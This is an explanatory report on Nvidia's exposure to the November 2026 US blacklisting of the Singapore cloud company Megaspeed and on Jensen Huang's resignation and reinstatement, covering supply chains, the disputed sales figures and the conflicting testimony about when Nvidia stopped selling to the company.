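# Nvidia's exposure to the November 2026 Megaspeed blacklisting and the Jensen Huang affair

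## Megaspeed, the people involved and the order of events

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that used to buy those GPUs in large numbers. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which names foreign parties to which nobody may send controlled American goods, software or technology without a licence. A few hours earlier, Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. He had resigned 11 days before, amid reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

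American investigators want to know whether Nvidia GPUs bought by Megaspeed ended up in China. That would be diversion, the sending of controlled goods to a user or place other than the one declared or permitted. Nvidia's board is separately investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service targeted its chief executive. Neither inquiry had finished when he was reinstated. Megaspeed told the Associated Press that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business", in a story published by ABC News as *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

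### Why China cannot buy the chips and Southeast Asia can

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has required a licence since October 2022 for sending the most capable AI chips to China. Its main stated concern was military. A GPU used to train a chatbot can also be used to train a model that picks targets or breaks into computer networks, and the exporter has little way of knowing how a chip is used once it has left the country. American officials therefore chose to limit how much advanced computing power China could buy, whatever its intended use. Economic rivalry is also a factor. In a joint statement on Megaspeed, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) called technologies such as semiconductors "among the most valuable and strategic assets of the U.S. economy". Washington has changed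 which chips are permitted several times since 2022. Jensen Huang has publicly argued that the policy deprives American firms of a market and pushes Chinese firms to build better chips of their own.

The licence requirement depends on where a chip is going and who is buying it. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were not restricted destinations while Megaspeed was growing, so a local company could ordinarily buy GPUs there that no one could ship to China. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that would have capped sales to most of the world, including Singapore and Malaysia, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. However, under rules that BIS issued in October 2023, a company headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, needs a licence wherever its data centre is. Megaspeed's ownership therefore affects whether sales to it were lawful.

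American export rules treat renting out a chip differently from shipping it. A customer in Shanghai who pays for time on a GPU in Malaysia receives no hardware, and the rules, which BIS wrote mainly for goods, generally did not restrict such rentals. If the data centre's owner sends the GPU itself on to Shanghai without a licence, that is diversion, which breaks American law. A Southeast Asian data centre that lawfully serves Chinese customers can look much like one used for smuggling, so someone has to visit and count the machines to tell them apart. American officials do this in end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are in the place the buyer declared and are being used as declared.

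*Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, says that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies in Singapore to take them into account and acts against those that use fraud to evade them. Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed therefore concerns possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, an offence under Singaporean law. The inquiry can run for years and, whether or not it leads to a conviction, need not establish whether anyone broke American rules.

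### Megaspeed

ChinaTechNews.com's *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026) describes Megaspeed as a company that rents out access to advanced Nvidia GPUs. Such services are for companies that want to train or run AI models without buying and housing the hardware. The diversion dispute is mainly about how much of Megaspeed's computing power went to Chinese companies, and whether they received it as a rented service or as physical chips.

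Megaspeed started in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of the Chinese video game developer 7Road. In March 2023 it took its present name, and all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company that uses Alice Huang's Chinese name. BIS still gives "7Road International" as an alias for both the Singapore and Thai Megaspeed companies on the Entity List.

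ABC News reported that by November 2023 public records no longer listed her as a director, and that the shares had gone to an entity owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman who also uses the name James Tan. In *The Megaspeed Mystery*, a Straits Times article, Cheong and Lim (2025) traced Tan's corporate interests through Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan but could not establish where he was. They went to the address of Monster Investment, a company he owns, and found a co-working space, where a receptionist told them that the membership database had no record of the company. On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed issued a statement under Tan's name, saying that it took its obligations under American export law "extremely seriously" and had cooperated with BIS inspections.

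On paper, Alice Huang's ownership lasted about eight months at most, but officials in two countries describe a much longer period of control. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describing an investigation that opened in February 2025, identified her as "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers" of Megaspeed and said she had knowingly given police inaccurate information to play down her role. The Departments of Commerce and Justice also named her as chief executive when describing an interview in June 2025. In May 2026, Culper Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), quoted a Megaspeed employee as saying she was "actually still our boss". Culper had a financial motive, but the official accounts do not rest on its report. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 and has no role there now, which implies that she had one until then.

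There is therefore strong evidence that she helped run the company long after the shares were no longer in her name. This does not establish who ultimately owned the shares, since a chief executive need not be an owner. The American licence rule depends on the location of the company's headquarters and of its ultimate parent.

Megaspeed grew rapidly in the same period. Singapore corporate records show its total assets rising roughly 90-fold from the end of 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, which implies a starting figure of about $33 million. To grow that much, a business that rents out GPUs has to acquire a great many of them quickly. The group also expanded beyond Singapore. Three of the seven companies that BIS listed in November 2026 have Megaspeed in their names, and BIS placed one each in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

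### The people

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia 33 years ago and was its only chief executive until November 2026. Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, is a businesswoman whom Singapore's government describes as a Hong Kong resident. The New York Times reported that US officials believed she was a Chinese spy. Beijing rejects the allegation as unsubstantiated, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had reached no such conclusion. Singapore never investigated her for espionage, and the Associated Press could not reach her for comment. A photograph caption in Deccan Chronicle's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left The Company in August 2025* (2026) places her at a dinner Jensen Huang hosted in Taipei in May 2025, during the Computex trade show.

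Tim Teter is Nvidia's general counsel, its most senior lawyer. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times report based on unnamed officials. According to that report, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce Department's investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS. The department says it acted "strictly by the book".

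Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer since 2013, was interim chief executive while Jensen Huang was out. Harvey Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the first chair of Nvidia's board on the day the company announced Huang's resignation, and kept the post after Huang was reinstated. The board's independent members hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, to conduct their investigation.

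Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick heads the department that investigated Megaspeed and later blacklisted it. Scott Bessent is Treasury Secretary. The End-User Review Committee decides whether to add a company to the Entity List. It includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury.

### Dates

Megaspeed's chips were in the news a year before its former chief executive was. Cheong and Lim's October 2025 article was about a "firm at centre of Nvidia chips probe". The second wave of coverage began with a New York Times story dated 29 October 2026, according to the link in Steele's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals* (2026). Ten days later, Nvidia's board announced its investigation, and Jensen Huang used NVIDIA's *A Message to Our Company* to apologise to employees for marital infidelity, without naming anyone.

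Accounts of Huang's resignation differ by a day. Nvidia announced it on 12 November as "effective immediately", but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Colette Kress Interim CEO After Huang Resigns* (2026) gives 11 November as the effective date. He may have resigned the evening before the announcement. The blacklisting also has more than one date. BIS filed the rule on 23 November, and Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported it that afternoon, but its official publication date in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, is 25 November.

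| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7Road International becomes Megaspeed; its shares pass to Huang Le Limited | ABC News |
| By November 2023 | Alice Huang is no longer a listed director; an entity owned by Tan Yong Pong holds her shares | ABC News |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into Megaspeed | Department of Commerce and Department of Justice |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs open their own investigation | Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs |
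| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Department of Commerce and Department of Justice |
| 22 May 2025 | Alice Huang attends a dinner hosted by Jensen Huang in Taipei | Deccan Chronicle |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list, an internal list of customers it will not supply | Department of Commerce and Department of Justice |
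| 24 June 2025 | BIS carries out an end-use check at Megaspeed; Singapore police interview Alice Huang and impound her passport | Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs |
| After the June 2025 check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Department of Commerce and Department of Justice |
| 7 July 2025 | Singapore asks US authorities for help in obtaining cooperation from Supermicro, an American server supplier | Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs |
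| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel contacts Commerce investigators, according to unnamed officials cited by the New York Times | Public Trust Tracker |
| 30 August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed, according to the company | ABC News |
| 18 October 2025 | The Straits Times publishes its article on Tan Yong Pong | Cheong and Lim |
| February 2026 | Singapore police find insufficient evidence that Alice Huang committed an offence over the declarations | Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs |
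| 26 February 2026 | Singapore returns her passport and she leaves, with a stern warning and a bar on re-entry | Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs |
| May 2026 | Culper Research publishes its report | ABC News |
| 29 October 2026 | The New York Times publishes its first story on Jensen Huang and Alice Huang | Steele |
| 8 November 2026 | Nvidia's board announces an independent investigation | Nvidia |
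| 8 November 2026 | Jensen Huang apologises to employees | Nvidia |
| 9 November 2026 | President Trump says the FBI is "looking into" a matter involving Nvidia's chief executive | Public Trust Tracker |
| 10 November 2026 | The board's independent members announce that they have hired Joon H. Kim | Nvidia |
| 12 November 2026 | Nvidia announces Jensen Huang's resignation and appoints Kress and Jones | Nvidia |
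| 12 November 2026 | Singapore publishes an account of its investigation, which continues against Megaspeed and six individuals | Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs |
| 15 November 2026 | Megaspeed announces an internal investigation by outside lawyers | ABC News |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce and Justice departments issue their joint statement | Department of Commerce and Department of Justice |
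| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia's board sets up a committee on national security and export controls | Nvidia |
| 23 November 2026 | Nvidia's board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang | Nvidia |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | Bot Mutiny |
| 25 November 2026 | Official publication date of the rule in the Federal Register | Bot Mutiny |
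| 1 December 2026 | No charges or court filings from the Commerce inquiry are public | Public Trust Tracker |

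## How Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed and what they were worth

Megaspeed bought most of its Nvidia GPUs from companies other than Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs indirectly, through distributors, server makers, cloud companies and regional partners. According to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build the chips into servers and sell them to data-centre operators, either directly or through intermediaries. Nvidia earns less from each server than the final buyer pays, and it depends on these hardware partners to learn who that buyer is.

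In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nearly all the public evidence is of indirect sales. In November 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson referred to GPUs "shipped to Megaspeed by our partners" in a remark to Bloomberg (*Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*). Nvidia also deals with Megaspeed directly on a smaller scale. Since Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, the Commerce Department has allowed it to send parts and replacement components, a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

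### From Nvidia to the company renting the chips

Megaspeed's main supplier was Aivres Systems, a server company in San Jose, California. Aivres is the American subsidiary of Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, according to the corporate-data company WireScreen, cited in the New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). The US government put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 for trying to acquire American technology for Chinese military supercomputers. Aivres dropped "Inspur" from its name after that listing, according to *CBS* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's account of a CBS News investigation.

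Aivres itself was not on the list. Legal experts told the New York Times that it could buy Nvidia chips freely because it was in California and recorded its sales as an American company. CBS News reported in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) that Aivres is one of at least two Californian Nvidia customers with Chinese owners. Kommersant reported that Aivres held Nvidia's highest partner status. Neither Inspur nor Aivres responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

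Nvidia has its best information at this first sale. It knows which chips the hardware partner ordered, how many, and at what price. It can also find out who owns the partner, and in this case the partner's former name made the link to Inspur easy to find.

The second sale was from Aivres to Speedmatrix, a subsidiary that Megaspeed set up in Malaysia in early 2024. The New York Times reproduced one of the import records, which shows that Speedmatrix imported $25.4 million worth of servers by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur on 27 June 2024. The servers contained H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers as a weaker version of its H100. Washington restricted the H800 too in late 2023. Speedmatrix's registered address on the shipping records was a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign on it. Its working office was in a shopping mall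 in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

Nvidia is not a party to its hardware partners' sales to Megaspeed, so it needs their records to count the chips. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg found the count Nvidia gave American officials for these sales was 50,000 chips too low, so either the records or Nvidia's use of them was incomplete. Nvidia also asked Super Micro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had the servers they had bought, according to a report in the Information cited by Fortune.

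Singapore's government had complained of "limited cooperation" from Super Micro in its inquiry. A company spokesperson replied that Megaspeed "is not, and has never been, a Supermicro customer" and that Super Micro had provided information voluntarily (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its*). Server makers also sell through intermediaries, so this denial alone does not settle whether Megaspeed ever had Super Micro machines.

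Megaspeed leased much of the space for its servers in Southeast Asia from other companies. Its largest site by far was at the Malaysian facilities of Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital owns, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). Nvidia can check what is installed at such a site by sending staff, as it did several times in 2025. It cannot tell from a hardware partner's invoice whether a server is running, in storage or gone. Tom's Hardware points out that individual GPUs also become much harder to trace once they are inside a complete system.

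In the last step, Megaspeed rents out the computing power. It advertises H100 servers and the GB200 NVL72, a rack from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, on its website. Its customers included the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which leased capacity at many of its Southeast Asian sites. Nvidia knows the least about this step. Megaspeed knows who signed the rental contract, but that company may be buying computing power for an affiliate or its own customers. Even Megaspeed's internal records, as Reuters describes them, do not identify the final users.

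### Nvidia Cloud Partner status

Nvidia gives Nvidia Cloud Partner status to companies that rent out computing power from its chips. A partner is certified to design, deploy and run Nvidia systems to Nvidia's standards, according to ServerNews' *Круг замкнулся* (2026), which reported on the American chip company Groq joining the programme in August 2026. Partner status can also bring commercial benefits. Kommersant says that RiCloud AI, another Californian company under Chinese ownership, has priority access to chips, software and technical support as a preferred Nvidia partner. Kommersant does not describe Megaspeed's terms, which may differ.

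Megaspeed became an Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2023, four days after its shares passed to Tan Yong Pong's company, according to *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), the Thai newspaper Thairath's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. At the end of that year, Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash. It then used its partner status to attract money. A 2024 investor presentation in Mandarin claimed that the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia Cloud Partner had been built, but didn't say where.

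Cloud Partner status does not change which exports are lawful. It also gives Nvidia's suppliers little protection. In April 2025, DIGITIMES reported that an executive at NationGate, a Malaysian company that assembles GPU servers, said the company could not control what a Cloud Partner did. He expected consequences for any partner that broke Nvidia's rules.

Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed was still an official Cloud Partner on 10 November 2026, almost a year and a half after Nvidia put it on the no-sell list. The two decisions are separate, but Nvidia was refusing to sell chips to a company that it still recognised as qualified to run them. The report came 13 days before the blacklisting, so Megaspeed may have lost that status since.

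Nvidia has meanwhile tightened its terms for cloud partners. It is telling them to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must reportedly also join a monitoring programme to qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A human resources manager at Megaspeed told the New York Times in 2025 that most of its clients were Chinese. If she meant that most of its revenue came from Chinese clients, Megaspeed would not have met the 51% requirement.

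### The competing totals

Published figures for Megaspeed's business range from $2 billion to $13.3 billion. Most of the spread comes from journalists counting different things.

| Amount | Period | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | June 2024 to June 2025 | More than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix in Malaysian trade records | The New York Times |
| At least $4.6 billion, or about 136,000 GPUs | 2023 to November 2025 | Megaspeed's Nvidia imports in Malaysian and Indonesian customs data | Bloomberg, summarised by Thairath |
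| $13.3 billion | 2024 and 2025 | 110 internal approvals for orders, deposits, loans, leases and other agreements | Reuters |

The New York Times used records from the trade-data company ImportGenius that covered one Malaysian subsidiary. Bloomberg's data, from the company Big Trade Data, also covered Indonesia and ran five months longer. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the Biden administration's permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. The New York Times had found only about $1 billion of imports in the nine months that included those weeks. The newspaper's October 2025 figure was therefore probably incomplete, even for the period it covered.

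A year later, the New York Times reported that a Megaspeed affiliate had bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) combines the two newspapers' figures into a range of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023, which is the best available estimate of the hardware Megaspeed acquired. The part based on customs data is a minimum because it excludes anything that entered Singapore or Thailand or arrived under another importer's name.

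Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* gives a higher figure of more than $7.5 billion. That figure covers three years of imports that the article links to Alice Huang personally, so it may include companies other than Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

### What is in the $13.3 billion

Reuters took its $13.3 billion total from Megaspeed's internal records. The total covers more than Nvidia hardware. Reuters' list of the largest entries, published in The Straits Times as *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), includes data-centre leases, refundable deposits and agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The main story, published by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) with the sum in Singapore dollars, is therefore wrong to describe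 the whole amount as "in contracts for Nvidia AI hardware". Reuters could not establish which of the transactions went ahead.

The individual amounts in that list add up to about $10.5 billion, excluding a $50 million refund and some monthly service contracts whose number Reuters does not give. Equipment orders make up only about a quarter of that total.

| Type of entry | Listed amount |
|---|---|
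| Apex: deposits and computing agreements | $5.6 billion |
| Aivres: servers, GB300 modules and components | $2.5 billion |
| Malaysian data-centre leases and proposed leases | $1.9 billion |
| Agreements between Megaspeed subsidiaries | $0.3 billion |
| Other equipment | $0.1 billion |

The largest customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, which BIS put on the Entity List on the same day as Megaspeed. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an agreement for computing power that runs to March 2028. Reuters' main story calls the second amount an order. However, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that under this kind of agreement Apex would use the chips in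 data centres abroad without buying them. Reuters had previously reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

These deposits may explain how a company with $5.7 million in cash could buy servers worth billions of dollars. They come to about $3.45 million a system in both entries. Megaspeed's order for GB300 modules from Aivres averaged $3.23 million each, and an Indonesian telecommunications company paid about $100 million for 32 Aivres racks of the slightly older GB200, or $3.1 million each, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. If the systems in the deposit entries were similar racks, Apex would have covered the full price of the hardware with its deposits, before paying any rent.

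No published record traces the money from Apex through Megaspeed to Aivres. If the money did go that way, Alibaba's subsidiary was financing the machines as well as renting them. American rules from 2023 restrict shipments of chips acquired on a Chinese company's behalf, so investigators would want to know who controlled the purchase. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions.

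Some hardware also seems to be counted more than once in the $13.3 billion. One entry is a $547 million order from Aivres for 2,248 servers with H200 chips, an improved version of the H100. Another is a $445 million agreement with Apex for 2,248 computing modules. The quantities match, so Megaspeed seems to have bought the servers in one transaction and rented them out in the other.

The GB300 entries show a similar match. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules from Aivres for $804 million, plus $136 million of components. A separate $1.1 billion agreement with Apex adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, where a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, for delivery by 28 February 2026. Spread over 249 modules, that capacity is exactly 180 petaflops each, the published speed of a GB300 rack in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so the two entries very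 probably concern the same machines. If so, counting both adds just over $2 billion to the total for hardware that cost $940 million.

Most of the rest is the cost of running the business. The largest lease, agreed with YTL DC South in May 2025, was worth $897 million for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity over seven years and required a $300 million bank guarantee. In August 2025 Megaspeed was considering a $781 million lease with Computility Technology for a 100-megawatt facility due in 2026. Roughly $300 million was in cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's own Singapore and Malaysian companies. Nvidia earned nothing from these transactions.

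### How many GPUs the Aivres orders contained

The Aivres orders can be checked against Bloomberg's customs count by converting servers into GPUs. The conversion assumes eight GPUs per H100 or H200 server and 72 per GB300 module, and uses the amended figure of 818 servers for the smaller H200 order.

| System | Units ordered | GPUs in each | Total GPUs | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 3,450 | 8 | 27,600 | $843 million |
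| H200 servers | 3,066 | 8 | 24,528 | $746 million |
| GB300 modules | 249 | 72 | 17,928 | $804 million |
| Total | | | 70,056 | $2.39 billion |

There is good evidence that each rack held 72 chips. 3DTested reports that number of Blackwell chips in each of the Aivres racks that went to Indonesia. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a separate deal for the Chinese company ByteDance, which involved about 500 Aivres systems and roughly 36,000 chips, or about 72 per system.

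Prices also indicate that the chips Megaspeed imported in November 2025 were probably most of its July 2025 order. The July order cost about $44,850 a chip, at 72 chips a module. Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported 17,544 GB300 chips in November for about $787 million, or about $44,860 each.

The other servers are assumed to have eight GPUs each because that is the standard design for H100 and H200 machines and because it fits the price. All four orders cost between $243,000 and $245,000 a server, or a little over $30,000 a GPU if each server held eight. If each held four, the price would be about $61,000 a GPU, more than Megaspeed was paying for the newer GB300.

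The result is about half of Bloomberg's 136,000 GPUs, and the $2.39 billion is about half of its $4.6 billion. The two counts are compatible, because Reuters published only the largest of the 110 entries and Megaspeed may have bought from other suppliers. More than half of Bloomberg's 136,000 GPUs, or over 68,000, were Blackwell chips, but the listed Aivres orders contain only 17,928. At least 50,000 of the roughly 66,000 GPUs missing from those orders must therefore be Blackwell.

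Apex's deposits may point to them. The 615 and 440 systems would together contain almost 76,000 GPUs if all were 72-chip racks. The deposits date from March 2025, just before Megaspeed's main burst of buying. But the two entries may overlap, and a deposit does not prove delivery. Another 85 racks of GB200 servers, or 6,120 GPUs, were due at a data centre in Bangkok in April 2025. These would not help close the gap if they went straight to Thailand, because Bloomberg did not count Thai imports.

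### Megaspeed's share of Nvidia's revenue

Megaspeed was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, but its purchases were small relative to Nvidia's revenue. Wikipedia's *Nvidia* gives the company's revenue as $130.6 billion in its 2025 financial year, and a later copy of the entry gives $215.9 billion for the year to 25 January 2026. These two years cover nearly all of Megaspeed's known imports. Purchases of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion would be 1.3% to 1.4% of the combined $346.5 billion.

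Nvidia's income from Megaspeed was less than the $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, because that is the value of complete servers, including the hardware partner's margin and any components from other manufacturers. Even the $7.5 billion figure would be only about 2.2% of Nvidia's revenue.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, gave a higher percentage in an October 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, putting Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2% of an American company's worldwide data-centre sales in the previous year. This matches the New York Times' figures of nearly $2 billion for Megaspeed and roughly $115 billion for Nvidia. However, the $2 billion was the lower, partial count of Megaspeed's imports, and it covered a period that ended several months after Nvidia's financial year.

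Nvidia lost some future sales as well. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the investment bank Morgan Stanley had projected that Megaspeed would buy up to $3.2 billion of Nvidia's most powerful computers over the following year. That is about 1.5% of Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2026, and Nvidia could sell the same chips to other customers as long as demand exceeded supply.

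Nvidia's business with Aivres is larger than its business with Megaspeed. Aivres exported about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited by Kommersant, and Megaspeed was only one of the recipients. Free Press Journal's *Inspur Group Allegedly Bypassed US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reports an allegation that the whole Inspur group obtained $5.6 billion of advanced American AI technology in the same period. In December 2026 Nvidia told Reuters that it had no plans to supply Aivres and was finishing its checks on the company.

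## Why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and what its inspections found

Nvidia's no-sell list, which witnesses and reporters also call a no-ship list or a block list, is company policy and has no legal force. Nvidia can add or remove a customer without asking the government, and selling to a customer on the list does not necessarily break American law. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, made the decision on Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told two House committees on 1 December 2026 that Teter was responsible for export compliance, checks on customers and dealings with government, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

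Nvidia has to know which companies belong to a customer before it can refuse them all. Teter testified the next day that Nvidia had also blocked Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. He said it had blocked companies in Alice Huang's network since November, presumably November 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). If that date is right, companies connected with her could have kept buying for a year or more after Nvidia cut off Megaspeed.

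### Huang's explanation to the Senate

Huang explained the decision to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported finding no evidence of diversion, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Some of the equipment was still in boxes, waiting for installation. Teter halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. Huang said he learned of the decision later and could not recall when.

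Huang's Senate testimony is a second-hand account. He did not say that he had visited the data centres or taken part in the decision, and two days earlier he had told the House committees that he did not recall or know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. He also told them that he had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but did not recall the details, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Someone at Nvidia may have briefed him between the two appearances, so his Senate testimony is better evidence of how Nvidia now explains the decision than of what Teter was thinking in 2025.

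Teter's testimony supports part of this account. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) highlights a passage in which Teter describes what happened when he told Huang about adding Megaspeed to the list, so the two men agree that Teter informed him. The committee has a political interest in the matter. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, and the Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman, Brian Mast, both Republicans, said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had basic compliance systems.

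An unopened box is a good reason to stop selling to a customer, because inspectors cannot read the serial numbers of the servers inside or rule out that the box holds older machines or nothing at all. Under American export rules, a seller that notices signs of diversion is expected to look into them before going ahead with a sale. But a customer may have an ordinary reason to refuse to open a box, such as not wanting to unpack delicate equipment before the room for it is ready.

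Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department that it was stopping sales. "I don't know the details of that, sir," Huang replied. He promised to find out, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). The answer could matter because American officials carried out their own end-use check at Megaspeed on 24 June 2025. If Nvidia's staff had already met resistance by then, they could have told the officials which boxes to open.

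Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). That does not contradict Huang, who was describing a visit by Nvidia. Megaspeed could have opened its boxes for government officials but refused to open them for Nvidia.

### June or October 2025

The Commerce and Justice departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on the no-sell list in June 2025. Stanciuc reports that an Nvidia spokesman also told the Wall Street Journal that the ban dated from June. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee says Teter told the House committees under oath that he had directed Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025.

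Nvidia was under pressure from investigators when it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Commerce had asked for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed the month before, as Rounds pointed out at the Senate hearing. Teter told lawmakers that American authorities had already sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). He also described a post-shipment review, which checked whether hardware had reached the place and customer named in the sales paperwork. By June, Nvidia had known for about six months that officials were interested in this customer. A request for records gives a company's lawyers a reason to stop shipments while they find out more, even though it is not an accusation.

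The New York Times and the Straits Times published long articles on Megaspeed in October 2025. On 13 October, Senator Cotton described the company to the Commerce Secretary as "yet another case of diversion", an allegation that Megaspeed denies.

Stanciuc reports, citing a person familiar with the call, that Teter told a White House official in about August 2026 that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of the bad publicity around Alice Huang. Teter also reportedly said she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed. The press had written little about her by June 2025, so this explanation fits October much better than June.

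Huang's account of the boxes fits either month, although The News International dates the events he described to June. The records request fits June, and the publicity fits October. Nvidia may have acted twice, perhaps halting shipments to Megaspeed in June and extending the block to Speedmatrix in October. That would reconcile the dates, but this is conjecture, and the committee's summary gives October for Megaspeed itself. The committee published that summary on the evening of the interview, so its staff may have misreported the month.

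The June date has more support, because two government departments with access to Nvidia's records gave it. But Teter made the decision, and he was under oath. If he did say October, Nvidia has not explained why its spokesman said June.

Mast told reporters that Teter's testimony "absolutely" contradicted Huang's (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). Nvidia replied that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's and that he had answered questions about its compliance programme. Huang had told the House that he did not know why Nvidia stopped the sales, so there was little in his testimony for Teter to contradict on that point.

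### What Nvidia said about its checks

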